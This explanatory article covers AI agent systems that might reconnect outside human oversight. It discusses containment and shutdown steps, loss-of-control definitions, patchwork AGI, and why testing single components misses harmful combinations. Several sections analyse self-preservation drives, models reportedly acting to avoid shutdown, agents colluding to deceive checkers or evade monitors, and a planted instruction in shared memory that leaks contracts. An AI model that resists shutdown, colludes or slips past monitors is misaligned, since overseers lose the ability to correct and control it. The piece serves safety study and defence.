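# Containing and shutting down AI components that could reconnect without oversight

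## What it means for AI components to reconnect, be contained and be shut down

AI systems increasingly consist of separate parts, which may run on different machines and belong to different companies. A component is any part that someone can run or store on its own: a model, an agent, a memory store, a tool, or a program that coordinates the rest. Engineers keep some components apart as a precaution, and operators stop components when something goes wrong. Reintegration is when separated or stopped components reconnect and act as one system. People who work on AI safety disagree about how likely this is to happen without human oversight, and about whether the reconnected components could do harm that none could do alone.

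Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to other text (the prompt). Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into the prompt. A surrounding program, the harness, makes up for this. It selects the instructions and memories that go into the prompt, presents the tools the model may call, carries out the calls, enforces permissions and adds the results to the prompt before the next step. An agent is an AI model connected to tools in this way, so that it takes actions as well as producing text.

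### An office system and what its parts hold

An office might use AI to write reports on its suppliers. Each request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among other agents and combines their results. It sends a search agent to find news and company filings, a document reader to extract the figures, and a code runner to calculate trends. All four share a memory store and call the same model, which an outside provider runs on its own servers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same division of labour, without the memory store, to show how a group of agents can produce a financial analysis that no single member could.

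| Component | What it holds | What remains when its process stops |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Instructions for dividing work; the plan for the current task | The instructions; the plan only if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Search agent | Instructions; a credential (a digital key) for a search service | The instructions and the credential, which still works |
| Document reader | Instructions; the text of the open document | The instructions and the original document |
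| Code runner | A workspace; a credential for the accounts database | Any change it has already made to the accounts |
| Memory store | Task instructions, data layouts, tool settings, earlier results | Everything |

The weights appear in no row because the office does not have them. They stay on the provider's servers whatever the office switches off.

By default, an agent loses most of its working state when it stops. According to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), knowledge in the weights persists, but observations, tool results and intermediate reasoning are lost when a session ends. Users then have to explain everything again, so engineers have built stores that preserve information between sessions. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes one that keeps, among other things, custom instructions, descriptions of the data, and tool configurations,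 including how to call each tool or sub-agent and what authentication it requires. Such a store therefore holds much of the information needed to reassemble the system, though not necessarily the credentials.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone further in a commercial service. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an agent in three parts: a log of everything that has happened, a harness, and a sandbox, which is the closed environment where the model's code runs. In an earlier design, all three shared one container, and the session was lost when the container failed. The log is now stored outside the harness, so if a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Code running in the sandbox cannot access credentials.

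The design is good engineering, but it makes it harder to tell when the system has stopped. If the office's orchestrator ran on such a service, killing its process would not end work on the supplier report, because a replacement could continue from the same step. Whether the system has stopped depends on where the log, the memory, the credentials and the weights are, and on who or what can start a process that uses them.

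### Three routes to reintegration

Most connections between components are deliberate. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the work, saves the plan to external memory in case its prompt grows too long, and typically starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. On the company's own internal test, the system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text users pay for) as an ordinary chat. The engineers knew of every connection because they had built it, and they added tracing to find out why an agent had failed. They still report that small changes to the lead agent altered the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. In the office, the equivalent is an employee who restarts the system after a fault, or reconnects the code runner without knowing why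 a colleague had disconnected it.

Agents can also find one another. Two common protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's account of A2A describes an "agent card", a short file that gives an agent's identity, abilities and address, and says how a caller must prove its own identity. The caller then receives a task number and progress reports, but does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

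Suppose the search agent finds a filing in Japanese and uses a translation agent that another firm runs. The office and the other firm can both know about the purchase without knowing which further agents the translation agent used. Even if the office had separated its search agent from its code runner, both might end up using the same outside service, and information could pass between them although nobody at the office had connected them. Each owner sees only part of the connection, and possibly nobody sees all of it. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about this kind of unplanned connection, which they think could produce patchwork AGI, general ability that arises from a network of agents none of which has it alone. Developers who assemble a system on purpose can at least build in safeguards.

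The remaining route is a channel that nobody approved, such as the one agents under test at OpenAI opened in July 2026. People may be unaware of such a link at first. Traces may exist in logs, but someone has to look for them and recognise what they mean. The opposite is a gated channel, where operators define every message in advance, record it and can block it. People can build deliberate connections this way, and an operator can require it for traffic over a common protocol. Unapproved channels bypass these controls, so people can't reliably infer how many connections exist from the number approved.

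### Containment, interruption, shutdown, deletion and threat neutralisation

People often use these words interchangeably, but the actions they describe affect the office system differently. Suppose a false instruction has entered the shared memory store and is causing the search agent to send supplier contracts to an outside address.

Containment means setting outside limits on what a component can reach, read, change or communicate with. For example, the staff could restrict the search agent to a short list of approved websites. This would stop the contracts from leaving, but every agent would keep running and the false instruction would still be in the store. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the word for the much more drastic step of stopping an incident already under way by acting on the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies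 on which an AI system depends. The everyday meaning covers precautions taken long before any incident.

In an interruption, staff pause the orchestrator between two steps, review what has happened, and decide whether to let it continue. A system is interruptible if authorised people can do this at any point and the system neither prevents the pause nor seeks it. The definition rules out seeking pauses because an agent that provoked them, for example to get out of a difficult task, would also be unreliable.

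Shutdown ends the processes, and the order of the steps can matter a great deal. If the code runner is halfway through correcting the accounts, an abrupt stop may leave one ledger changed and another not. If a recovery program restarts failed agents, someone has to disable it before stopping the agents, or it will restart them. A safe shutdown leaves no dangerous half-finished action and no part able to restart without authorisation. For the office, that means completing or reversing the accounting entry, switching off automatic recovery, ending the four agents' processes and withdrawing their credentials.

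Deletion erases what is stored. Wiping the memory store would remove the false instruction and every useful record, but leave the provider's weights unchanged. It might also destroy the evidence of how the instruction got in. An office can shut a system down completely without deleting anything, or delete the memory while the agents are still running.

Threat neutralisation removes the cause of the incident before anyone relaxes containment. Gruetzemacher treats it as a separate step because lifting containment while the cause remains returns conditions to what they were before. In the office, the staff could block the outside address, shut everything down, wait a week and restart, and the search agent would read the same instruction and try again. Neutralisation here means finding and removing that entry and any copies of it.

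How hard containment and shutdown are depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher separates accidental cases, in which the trouble comes from the way systems interact, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against human control. Disabling a coordination mechanism may be enough in an accidental case, but an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other devices or restart itself once restrictions ease. Gruetzemacher treats the adversarial case as a planning assumption and does not claim that it has occurred.

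### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely used definition of loss of control: scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that malfunctions and mails out contracts for an afternoon may get an office into serious trouble with its suppliers, but it doesn't meet this definition, because the office can regain control by revoking a few credentials.

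Other definitions differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases in which people passively cede it. The Safety Report's discussion concentrates on active cases, in which systems undermine control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses a broader definition. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), loss of control means that models diverge so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. If the office staff spent that afternoon trying and failing to stop the search agent, IST's definition might cover it. A claim that loss of control is likely, or implausible, is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition its author is using.

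The Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control in its own, demanding sense. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Containment restricts the AI's reach and permissions, so it can reduce the danger even when nobody can tell what a model's propensities are. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low for loss of control. Later that year, the Singapore Consensus still described the evidence as bearing on particular capabilities, not as showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

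### Why it is hard to count AIs

There are several defensible ways to count the office's AIs. Each of its four agents could count as one. The agents all run on one set of weights, which also serves the provider's other customers, so if each set of weights counts as one AI, the office shares a single very large AI with those customers. The four agents also read and write one memory, which might make them one system for as long as it connects them.

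Philosophers call this difficulty the individuation problem. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines it as the problem of saying which processes and outputs of language models belong to the same mind, both at one moment and over time. The paper points out that the problem arises even for someone who regards talk of minds in machines as a useful fiction. *Position* (2025) shows that in the simplest case, a bare model with no memory or tools, an observer has only one question and one answer to go on, and a slight change in the question may bring out what looks like a different agent.

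In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that courts assigning liability need to know which AI did the damage, because penalising the wrong one deters nobody. They propose treating as a single agent any collection of models, copies and conversations that behaves as though it pursued one coherent set of aims. They concede that this is difficult to apply. Copies can multiply and vanish within minutes. Someone may copy the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation. An agent may also change piece by piece, as the office's agent would if the provider updated the model in March and the staff rewrote the instructions in April and cleared the memory in May. Observers can judge only by behaviour, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different ends.

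What counts as shutting down an agent depends on how agents are counted. Arbel and colleagues argue that ending one conversation shuts down an agent if that conversation has its own goals, but not if every running copy of the model shares the same goals, because the other copies carry on. They apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models, which the company made partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. They argue that such a promise can make an agent more willing to accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares the agent's goals.

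For much practical work, the staff can avoid the puzzle by listing the components and the connections between them, and asking which components can still act together. The puzzle returns with identical copies, because cutting the connection between them does not make them any less alike. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents running on one base model may have fewer conflicts of aim than a group of different agents would.

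### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether parts ever reconnect without people joining them, outside tests that give them an unusual opportunity or reason to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but supports continued monitoring of the capabilities that would make them possible. What the parts would gain by reconnecting is also unsettled. The office's four agents can together write a report that none could write alone, but this does not show that an unplanned combination would be equally capable, or capable of something worse.

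The office can end its own processes, but it has no authority over the provider's servers or the translation firm's agents. If a system has many owners, there may be no one who can stop all of it. Containment can also disrupt normal work. Removing the log that lets work survive a stop would leave that work unprotected from ordinary crashes, and cutting the connection that might carry a harmful message would also cut off the supplier figures it usually carries. In the extreme cases Gruetzemacher plans for, containment could mean shutting down networks or power supplies that people's lives depend on.

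## The view that joined components could slip out of control

Most safety research assumes that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do, will be a single model that one developer builds and can test. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this assumption overlooks a plausible alternative, patchwork AGI, in which general ability first appears in a network of agents. No single developer could test such a network before it went into use.

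### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The hypothesis starts from the fact that AI abilities are uneven. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then fail at an easy one, and Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model or agent came close to the full range of human skills. Single models have improved quickly since, and the hypothesis matters less if one of them reaches that range before any network does. Agents are even more uneven than models, because developers give each one particular tools, and a harness that suits one kind of work can make the agent worse at others. Agents therefore tend to be specialists, and one agent's strengths may fill another's gaps.

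The specialists have to communicate and divide the work to combine their skills. Tomašev and colleagues think common protocols such as MCP and A2A may increase general ability as much as improvements in the agents themselves, because the protocols let one agent find and use another's skills. An orchestrator can divide the work, as in the office that writes supplier reports, but agents might also borrow or buy skills directly from one another without a central coordinator.

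Businesses have an economic reason to connect AI components. For most tasks, the largest model costs more than its extra quality is worth, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce many specialised agents and improving software for routing work among them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. Eric Drexler described a similar idea in 2019, when he presented AI as a collection of limited services.

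The timing depends on the cost of putting agents to work. While that cost stays high, connections between agents stay sparse. If common standards cut it to almost nothing, the network could grow dense faster than people build safeguards for it. General ability might accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues are describing a future network, much more integrated than today's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and suggests that groups of AGI agents might together become superintelligent, with ability growing in proportion to the group's size or faster.

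A patchwork could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Containing the software would then be only part of the task, and someone hired to collect a parcel might not know what larger plan the errand was part of.

### Signs that a patchwork has formed

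Developers can test a new model before its release date, but a patchwork might form with no release date and no prior testing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. The four agents in the office meet the first condition whenever they finish a supplier report, but they fail the second because they only produce supplier reports. To apply the test more widely, monitors would track the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete and how often new collaborations produce a new kind of ability.

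Another sign would be a sub-network of agents that stays together and carries heavy traffic, which monitors could look for by mapping which agents exchange messages. Tomašev and colleagues call this a possible "intelligence core". They would look especially closely at a sudden jump in problem-solving that came with closer coordination and a build-up of resources.

The structural sign would probably produce many false alarms, because any well-run accounts department that used agents would also show up as a stable, dense cluster. It could also miss real cases, because agents can create subagents and operators copy, delete and restart agents, so a cluster may look different from one hour to the next. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the available methods come from the study of human social networks and may need extending. They also accept that a patchwork might form gradually, without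 crossing a threshold, in which case monitors would have to track its rate of growth. All of this assumes that somebody can see the whole map, which is unlikely when the agents belong to several firms.

### The argument in five premises

General ability is not yet danger. The argument that unplanned combinations could do serious harm needs further steps, and it is easier to assess with the steps written out:

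1. The components have complementary abilities, so together they can do something that none can do alone.
2. A channel connects them.
3. Something coordinates their work.
4. They share a goal, or a goal spreads from one to the others.
5. Nobody evaluates the combination.

If all five hold, a group of agents could pursue a harmful end with abilities that nobody knew it had.

Complementary abilities are common in ordinary work. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, analysed 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once. In one of the paper's examples, a travel service can find the best price only after it has the customer's profile, the flights and the hotels. The figure does not measure how often such combinations are harmful. Spera works for a company whose methods, including this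 one, are under a provisional patent. Tests on two further datasets were still pending.

Components don't need to be very intelligent to be harmful in combination. In the office, the document reader can see supplier contracts but cannot send anything out, and the search agent can reach the internet but cannot open the contracts. Together they can leak a contract. The two agents complement each other because of their permissions, and would do so even if both ran on the same mediocre model.

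The premise that components have a channel between them is the easiest to satisfy, because firms pay to connect agents and a shared memory store works as well as direct messages. It is also the easiest to rule out when one organisation owns both ends of the channel. That organisation can close a connection it knows about, but it may never learn of one that runs through another firm's service.

### How far coordination goes

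Suppose a task has four steps, each needing a different specialist, so that no specialist could finish it alone. If each specialist succeeds 90 per cent of the time, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the group finishes the task with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With twenty such steps, the probability falls to about 12 per cent.

| Success at each step | Four steps | Twenty steps |
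|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

The top row supports the sceptics. A long chain of unplanned cooperation between imperfect agents will usually break, and the failures give people a chance to notice. A group that succeeds 12 per cent of the time also doesn't *routinely* solve the task, so it would not meet the test for patchwork AGI.

Others worry because of the bottom row, which a group could reach without better agents. If a checker catches every failed step and allows one more independent attempt, the success rate for each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, because both attempts fail only one time in a hundred. This change in coordination alone raises the success rate for the twenty-step task from 12 to 82 per cent. A single success is also enough to cause some harms. A group that made ten independent attempts at a task it completes 12 per cent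 of the time would have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

However, the agents' failures may not be independent, because agents that run on the same model may fail on the same problems. If their failures coincided perfectly, the four-step task would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but a retry would not help, because it would fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of agent populations. In the model, an operator can tip a population into a coordinated state by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of the channel. The agents themselves do not change, so tests of each agent's abilities would not detect the shift. Some populations in the model cannot reach this state however strong the orchestration is, and nobody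 yet knows which kind real networks of agents resemble.

### Whether the agents need a shared goal

*Worse Together* (2026) found that when each agent in a team serves a different user, the agents' interactions can make the group's results worse. A team leader can help, but a system that arises on its own may not have one. The paper contrasts these teams with the agents involved in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents shared the goal of solving a security task, while agents that represent different people may have different or competing goals.

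A goal can still spread if a false instruction enters the office's shared memory. Every agent that reads the instruction may start working towards the same goal, even though nobody chose it for the group. Agents built on the same model might also share tendencies from their training.

The shared goal is the weakest of the five premises when a network has many owners, but the argument can partly do without it. Agents with conflicting goals can do damage through the conflict itself, for example by bidding against one another for something scarce. Without a shared goal, the argument still gives reason to fear interactions that nobody can stop in time, but not agents acting together against people.

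### Why tests of single components do not bound the whole

The premise that nobody evaluates the combination matters because testing every component is not enough. Spera gives the smallest example of why. Two abilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, are permitted, an outcome *f* is forbidden, and anyone who has both abilities can reach *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, but the two agents combined can reach *f*. In the office, *u*₁ is reading confidential contracts, *u*₂ is sending data outside, and *f* is a leak. Testing either agent more thoroughly would reveal nothing, because neither agent has anything wrong with it.

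Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The same framework offers a partial remedy. If engineers can list the forbidden outcomes and the rules that lead to them, they can work out the smallest dangerous combinations once, which may be slow, and then quickly check each new group against those combinations. The office could probably list the outcomes and rules for four agents, but it is hard to see who could do so for general-purpose agents, whose useful combinations are still being discovered.

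A related proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) concerns agents that exchange messages. Each sender sends one fixed number, and each receiver runs a dangerous program only if its own number arrives. Every agent is safe alone, because senders never do anything dangerous and a receiver on its own never gets a number. A sender and receiver together are unsafe only when their numbers match.

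Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, so no list can meet this requirement. A stricter list could still keep people safe by banning every receiver, but it would also ban many harmless pairs.

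Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can jointly carry out a harmful computation even though neither agent's own part is harmful. This case avoids the objection that the receiver was dangerous all along because it was carrying a dangerous program. A monitor that sees only one agent would approve that agent's part. A monitor that sees every agent would remove this particular blind spot, but agents that belong to different firms may each have a separate monitor.

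Checking the whole system is possible in principle when memory and running time have fixed limits, but the number of combinations makes it difficult. If each agent has 1,000 possible states, four agents have a trillion joint states, and twenty have 10⁶⁰. Franco and Gershenson prove that, in the worst case, a group can be as hard to check as the hardest single agents they consider, even when each of its members is trivial to check. These results rule out a general guarantee, but the proofs use artificial agents and don't show how often real agents that are safe alone are unsafe together.

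People can test the assembled system without examining every state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the agents together in a closed environment, in the configuration their owners will use, over many rounds. Failures that come from interaction need time to develop and spread, so a set of questions and answers generally won't reveal them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* tells deployers to test for such failures even when each agent has passed earlier safety evaluations. It also calls for tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

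The office could follow this advice in a week or two. But when a network's members belong to dozens of firms and change daily, nobody is in a position to assemble it for a test, and it has no fixed configuration to test. The premise that nobody evaluates the whole is strongest for networks like this.

### Whether a collective has reason to keep running

The argument so far gives no reason why a group of agents would resist being stopped, but an older argument might. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. These drives include protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

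The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it would act to prevent it. It would also seek computing power and energy, because these help with chess as with almost everything. Nobody has to program either tendency. Later writers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals converge on the same means. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of π but would still have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats.

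The conclusion is weaker than the examples suggest. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a capable system may have a reason to stay active when that helps its goal, but this does not mean that every system will protect itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Gallow, who used decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but no better than even odds that it would make choices that promoted its own survival.

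The argument is harder still to apply to a collective. Omohundro's systems have consistent preferences, or are under pressure to acquire them. He illustrates inconsistency with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. A group can have circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three agents rank plans A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. In a majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The group has no stable favourite, and so no settled goal to protect. Omohundro remarked in the talk that conflicts between "local rationalities" often make a collective irrational.

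Tomašev and colleagues point out that human groups such as corporations can have aims distinct from those of their members. But a corporation has directors and rules for reaching decisions, and a loose market of agents may have nothing comparable. If it doesn't, Omohundro's argument gives little reason to expect the market as a whole to defend itself.

This argument applies better to a group whose orchestrator has a goal of its own. The specialists are resources for the orchestrator, so it would have the same reason to keep them running that the chess robot has to keep its computer. The argument also applies to copies that share one goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a system might protect itself by making copies or proxies and dispersing them. Losing one copy would matter less, but each would usually still have reason to preserve itself, because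 it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The group might therefore be harder to stop than any of its members.

Some groups would keep running without having any goal. If an automatic recovery program restarted the office's agents after a shutdown, an observer who saw only that they came back could easily mistake this for self-protection.

### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

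The two possible outcomes correspond to Gruetzemacher's distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control. A patchwork could become an adversary only if its components shared a goal, or a dominant agent had one, and that goal gave it a reason to resist. These conditions are the least certain parts of the argument.

Accidental loss of control needs neither. Gruetzemacher suggests that people might depend on AI systems for so long that they lose essential skills, or can't agree to switch the systems off. Gruetzemacher also suggests that agents might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene during a failure, or compete for resources so fast that they exhaust an energy supply or the available cash in a financial market before people can react. All of this could happen while every agent was doing what its owner asked. Accidental loss of control is the stronger reason to worry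 about joined components because it requires fewer assumptions.

Whether a case is accidental or adversarial also affects how people should respond. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are prepared in advance and quick to reset, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. An adversary adapts to whatever people do, so adversarial cases call for escalating measures that people authorise and keep in place. If people mistook an adversarial case for an accidental one, the system could resume as soon as the breaker reset. They could also make the opposite mistake and shut down a national network over a fault that a brief pause would have ended.

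Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, and a patchwork might be an overlapping case if it formed by accident and later included an agent with a goal to defend. It is also unclear whether an accident that ends when someone breaks a connection meets the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. It might in a payment system or a power grid, where breaking the connection could itself do enormous harm.

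## The view that components stay manageable unless people combine them

Some writers accept that connected components can do more than separate ones, but doubt that components will have channels, coordination and a shared goal all at once unless somebody arranges it. On this view, the people who assemble an AI system can also limit it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, supports this view by describing how very capable AI could consist of limited services. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support it by comparing AI with other powerful technologies that people have learned to control.

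### Broad ability from limited services

Being switched off would stop Omohundro's chess robot from playing more games, so it has a reason to resist. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to using this kind of agent as the model for all advanced AI. He argues that researchers took it from an idealised picture of human decision-making instead of looking at how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do.

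In Drexler's account, developers produce services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A collection of services could eventually cover almost any task, because one service would be to develop new ones. Each could be extremely capable within its limits. In Drexler's example, a translation system might draw on broad knowledge of the world and outperform every human translator, but still do nothing except translate. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described agents as useful products of this technology rather than its centre.

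Suppose the office gives a translation service one Japanese filing, a small budget and ten minutes. Once the service has delivered the translation, running longer or rejoining the search agent would not improve it, so a component with a task like this has no reason to reconnect. Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can serve any goal. Writers on AI risk often use the thesis to argue that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it could equally have a small goal that can be completed, and that not every goal leads to drives like self-protection.

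Larger projects still require someone to combine the services. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler proposes that competing models draft plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people. He compares this to a human organisation, which can achieve far more than any one employee without being a superhuman person. He expects the system to accept correction as part of its normal work, because sensible plans include ways to revise them.

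Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, warns that AI services could empower malicious people or help somebody build a dangerous agent. It also calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging, a concern close to the worry behind patchwork AGI. Revisiting the report four years later, Drexler judged that his general model fitted reality quite well, although large language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

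### Six conditions that affect collusion

Services that check one another offer little protection if they collude, meaning they cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler argued in 2019, and again in 2022 and 2025, that collusion is fragile and that designers can make it more so. He claims that designers can find arrangements that prevent it, so nobody should assume that capable systems will inevitably act as one. He doesn't claim that AI systems never collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder.

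| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The office system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few components | Many components | Four agents |
| Defectors | A scheme that works without everyone | A scheme that one defector ruins | Two agents are enough to leak a contract |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | One model behind all four agents |
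| Communication | Free exchange between any two | A few limited channels | A memory store open to all |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions with limited visibility | Earlier results remain in memory |
| Knowledge | Circumstances known to all | No shared knowledge of strategic facts | Shared instructions and settings |

In every row of the table, the office system has the condition that makes collusion easier, although nobody designed it to permit collusion. Its engineers wanted a system that was cheap and easy to maintain. Drexler thinks that good engineering naturally leads to conditions that make collusion harder, but this example suggests that designing for convenience can make it easier.

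Having many components makes a scheme among them less likely only if one component can ruin it by not joining. Suppose each component has a 60 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others. If the scheme needs every component, its chance of forming is about 8 per cent with five components and 0.004 per cent with twenty. If it needs only a majority, the chance rises from 68 per cent with five to 76 per cent with twenty. A designer who adds more checkers should therefore let any one of them stop a plan.

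Even that precaution can fail if the components are too similar. If they were identical copies that always made the same choice, the chance that all of them joined would stay at 60 per cent however many there were. Drexler wants systems with different histories and opposed objectives, such as a critic that succeeds by finding faults in another system's plan. Many real systems lack this diversity because they run on one model. A designer can count the copies' agreement as one opinion and get a second from a different model. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the second opinion may not be fully independent.

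Limiting communication makes it harder for components to agree on a scheme, so the office could replace the shared memory store with a gated channel that carries only company names, dates and figures. But coordination doesn't always require messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market.

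Repeated interaction can favor collusion between components. In a simple game, two components are hiding the same fault, and each gains 3 points for every round in which both stay silent. If one exposes the other, it gains 5 points once, and each gets 1 point in every later round. Exposure scores higher when there is only one round. If each round has a probability *w* of leading to another, the expected total is 3/(1 − *w*) for staying silent and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) for exposure, so silence does at least as well once *w* reaches one half. To avoid this, Drexler proposes giving a fixed model a series of problems without any history of the earlier ones. Agents with persistent memory are closer to the repeated game.

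The last condition is limited knowledge, since components that don't know which others exist, or who is checking them, will struggle to plan a joint deception. Drexler suggests training each system only on information relevant to its task. This is difficult with general language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, but a deployer can still withhold the details of a particular installation.

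Critics reply that if twenty systems far more intelligent than their designers would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way. Drexler's conditions partly answer this, because opposed objectives change what the systems would gain and limited channels change what they can arrange. Designers can test that answer on current agents, but not on systems that don't exist yet. The office example shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether designers create those conditions.

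### Control through ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on how the components relate to one another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they focus on power, the ability to change the world. They argue that a highly capable AI system may have little power if people limit its access to money, equipment and sensitive systems.

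Proponents of this view reject two extreme forms of control. If a person has to approve every action, that person may start approving actions without checking them, or the system may lose to a faster, less safe competitor. If people rely only on a model's training, they leave the safety decisions to the AI. Between these extremes, organisations can audit a system before and during use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give each component only the access it needs, use circuit breakers, and make important actions reversible. In the office, the document reader might have access only to the files for the current report, while the code runner might propose changes to a copy of the accounts.

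The essay also explains why controls on a model are not enough. A criminal planning a fraudulent email campaign might use a model to gather public information and then write a persuasive message. Neither task is necessarily malicious. The harm comes from how the criminal combines them, and the model may have no information about that. Spera, and Franco and Gershenson, also show that harmless parts can form a harmful whole, but in this example a person combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Many such defences would also work if no person had planned the combination. For example, a rule that blocks confidential contracts from leaving the office works equally well whether a thief or a malfunctioning orchestrator tries to send them.

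Gradual adoption gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They believe safety also partly explains why, among self-driving car companies, the more cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

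The car example is encouraging, but car crashes are visible and regulators can revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because harms were hard to trace to particular products and regulators acted slowly. A network of agents with many owners may be closer to social media. If the office's search agent received a false figure that had passed through three other firms' agents, it might be hard to prove which firm caused any resulting loss.

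*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. Agents may also interact quickly once a firm has connected them, even if adoption across the economy is slow. And slow adoption offers no protection during development, when engineers may test a new system's most dangerous abilities before any customer uses it.

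### Resilience instead of drastic restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such concentration can leave many applications dependent on one model, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that model may be able to exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of developers who build complex organisations of agents to run alongside human ones, and would rather integrate agents into existing organisations.

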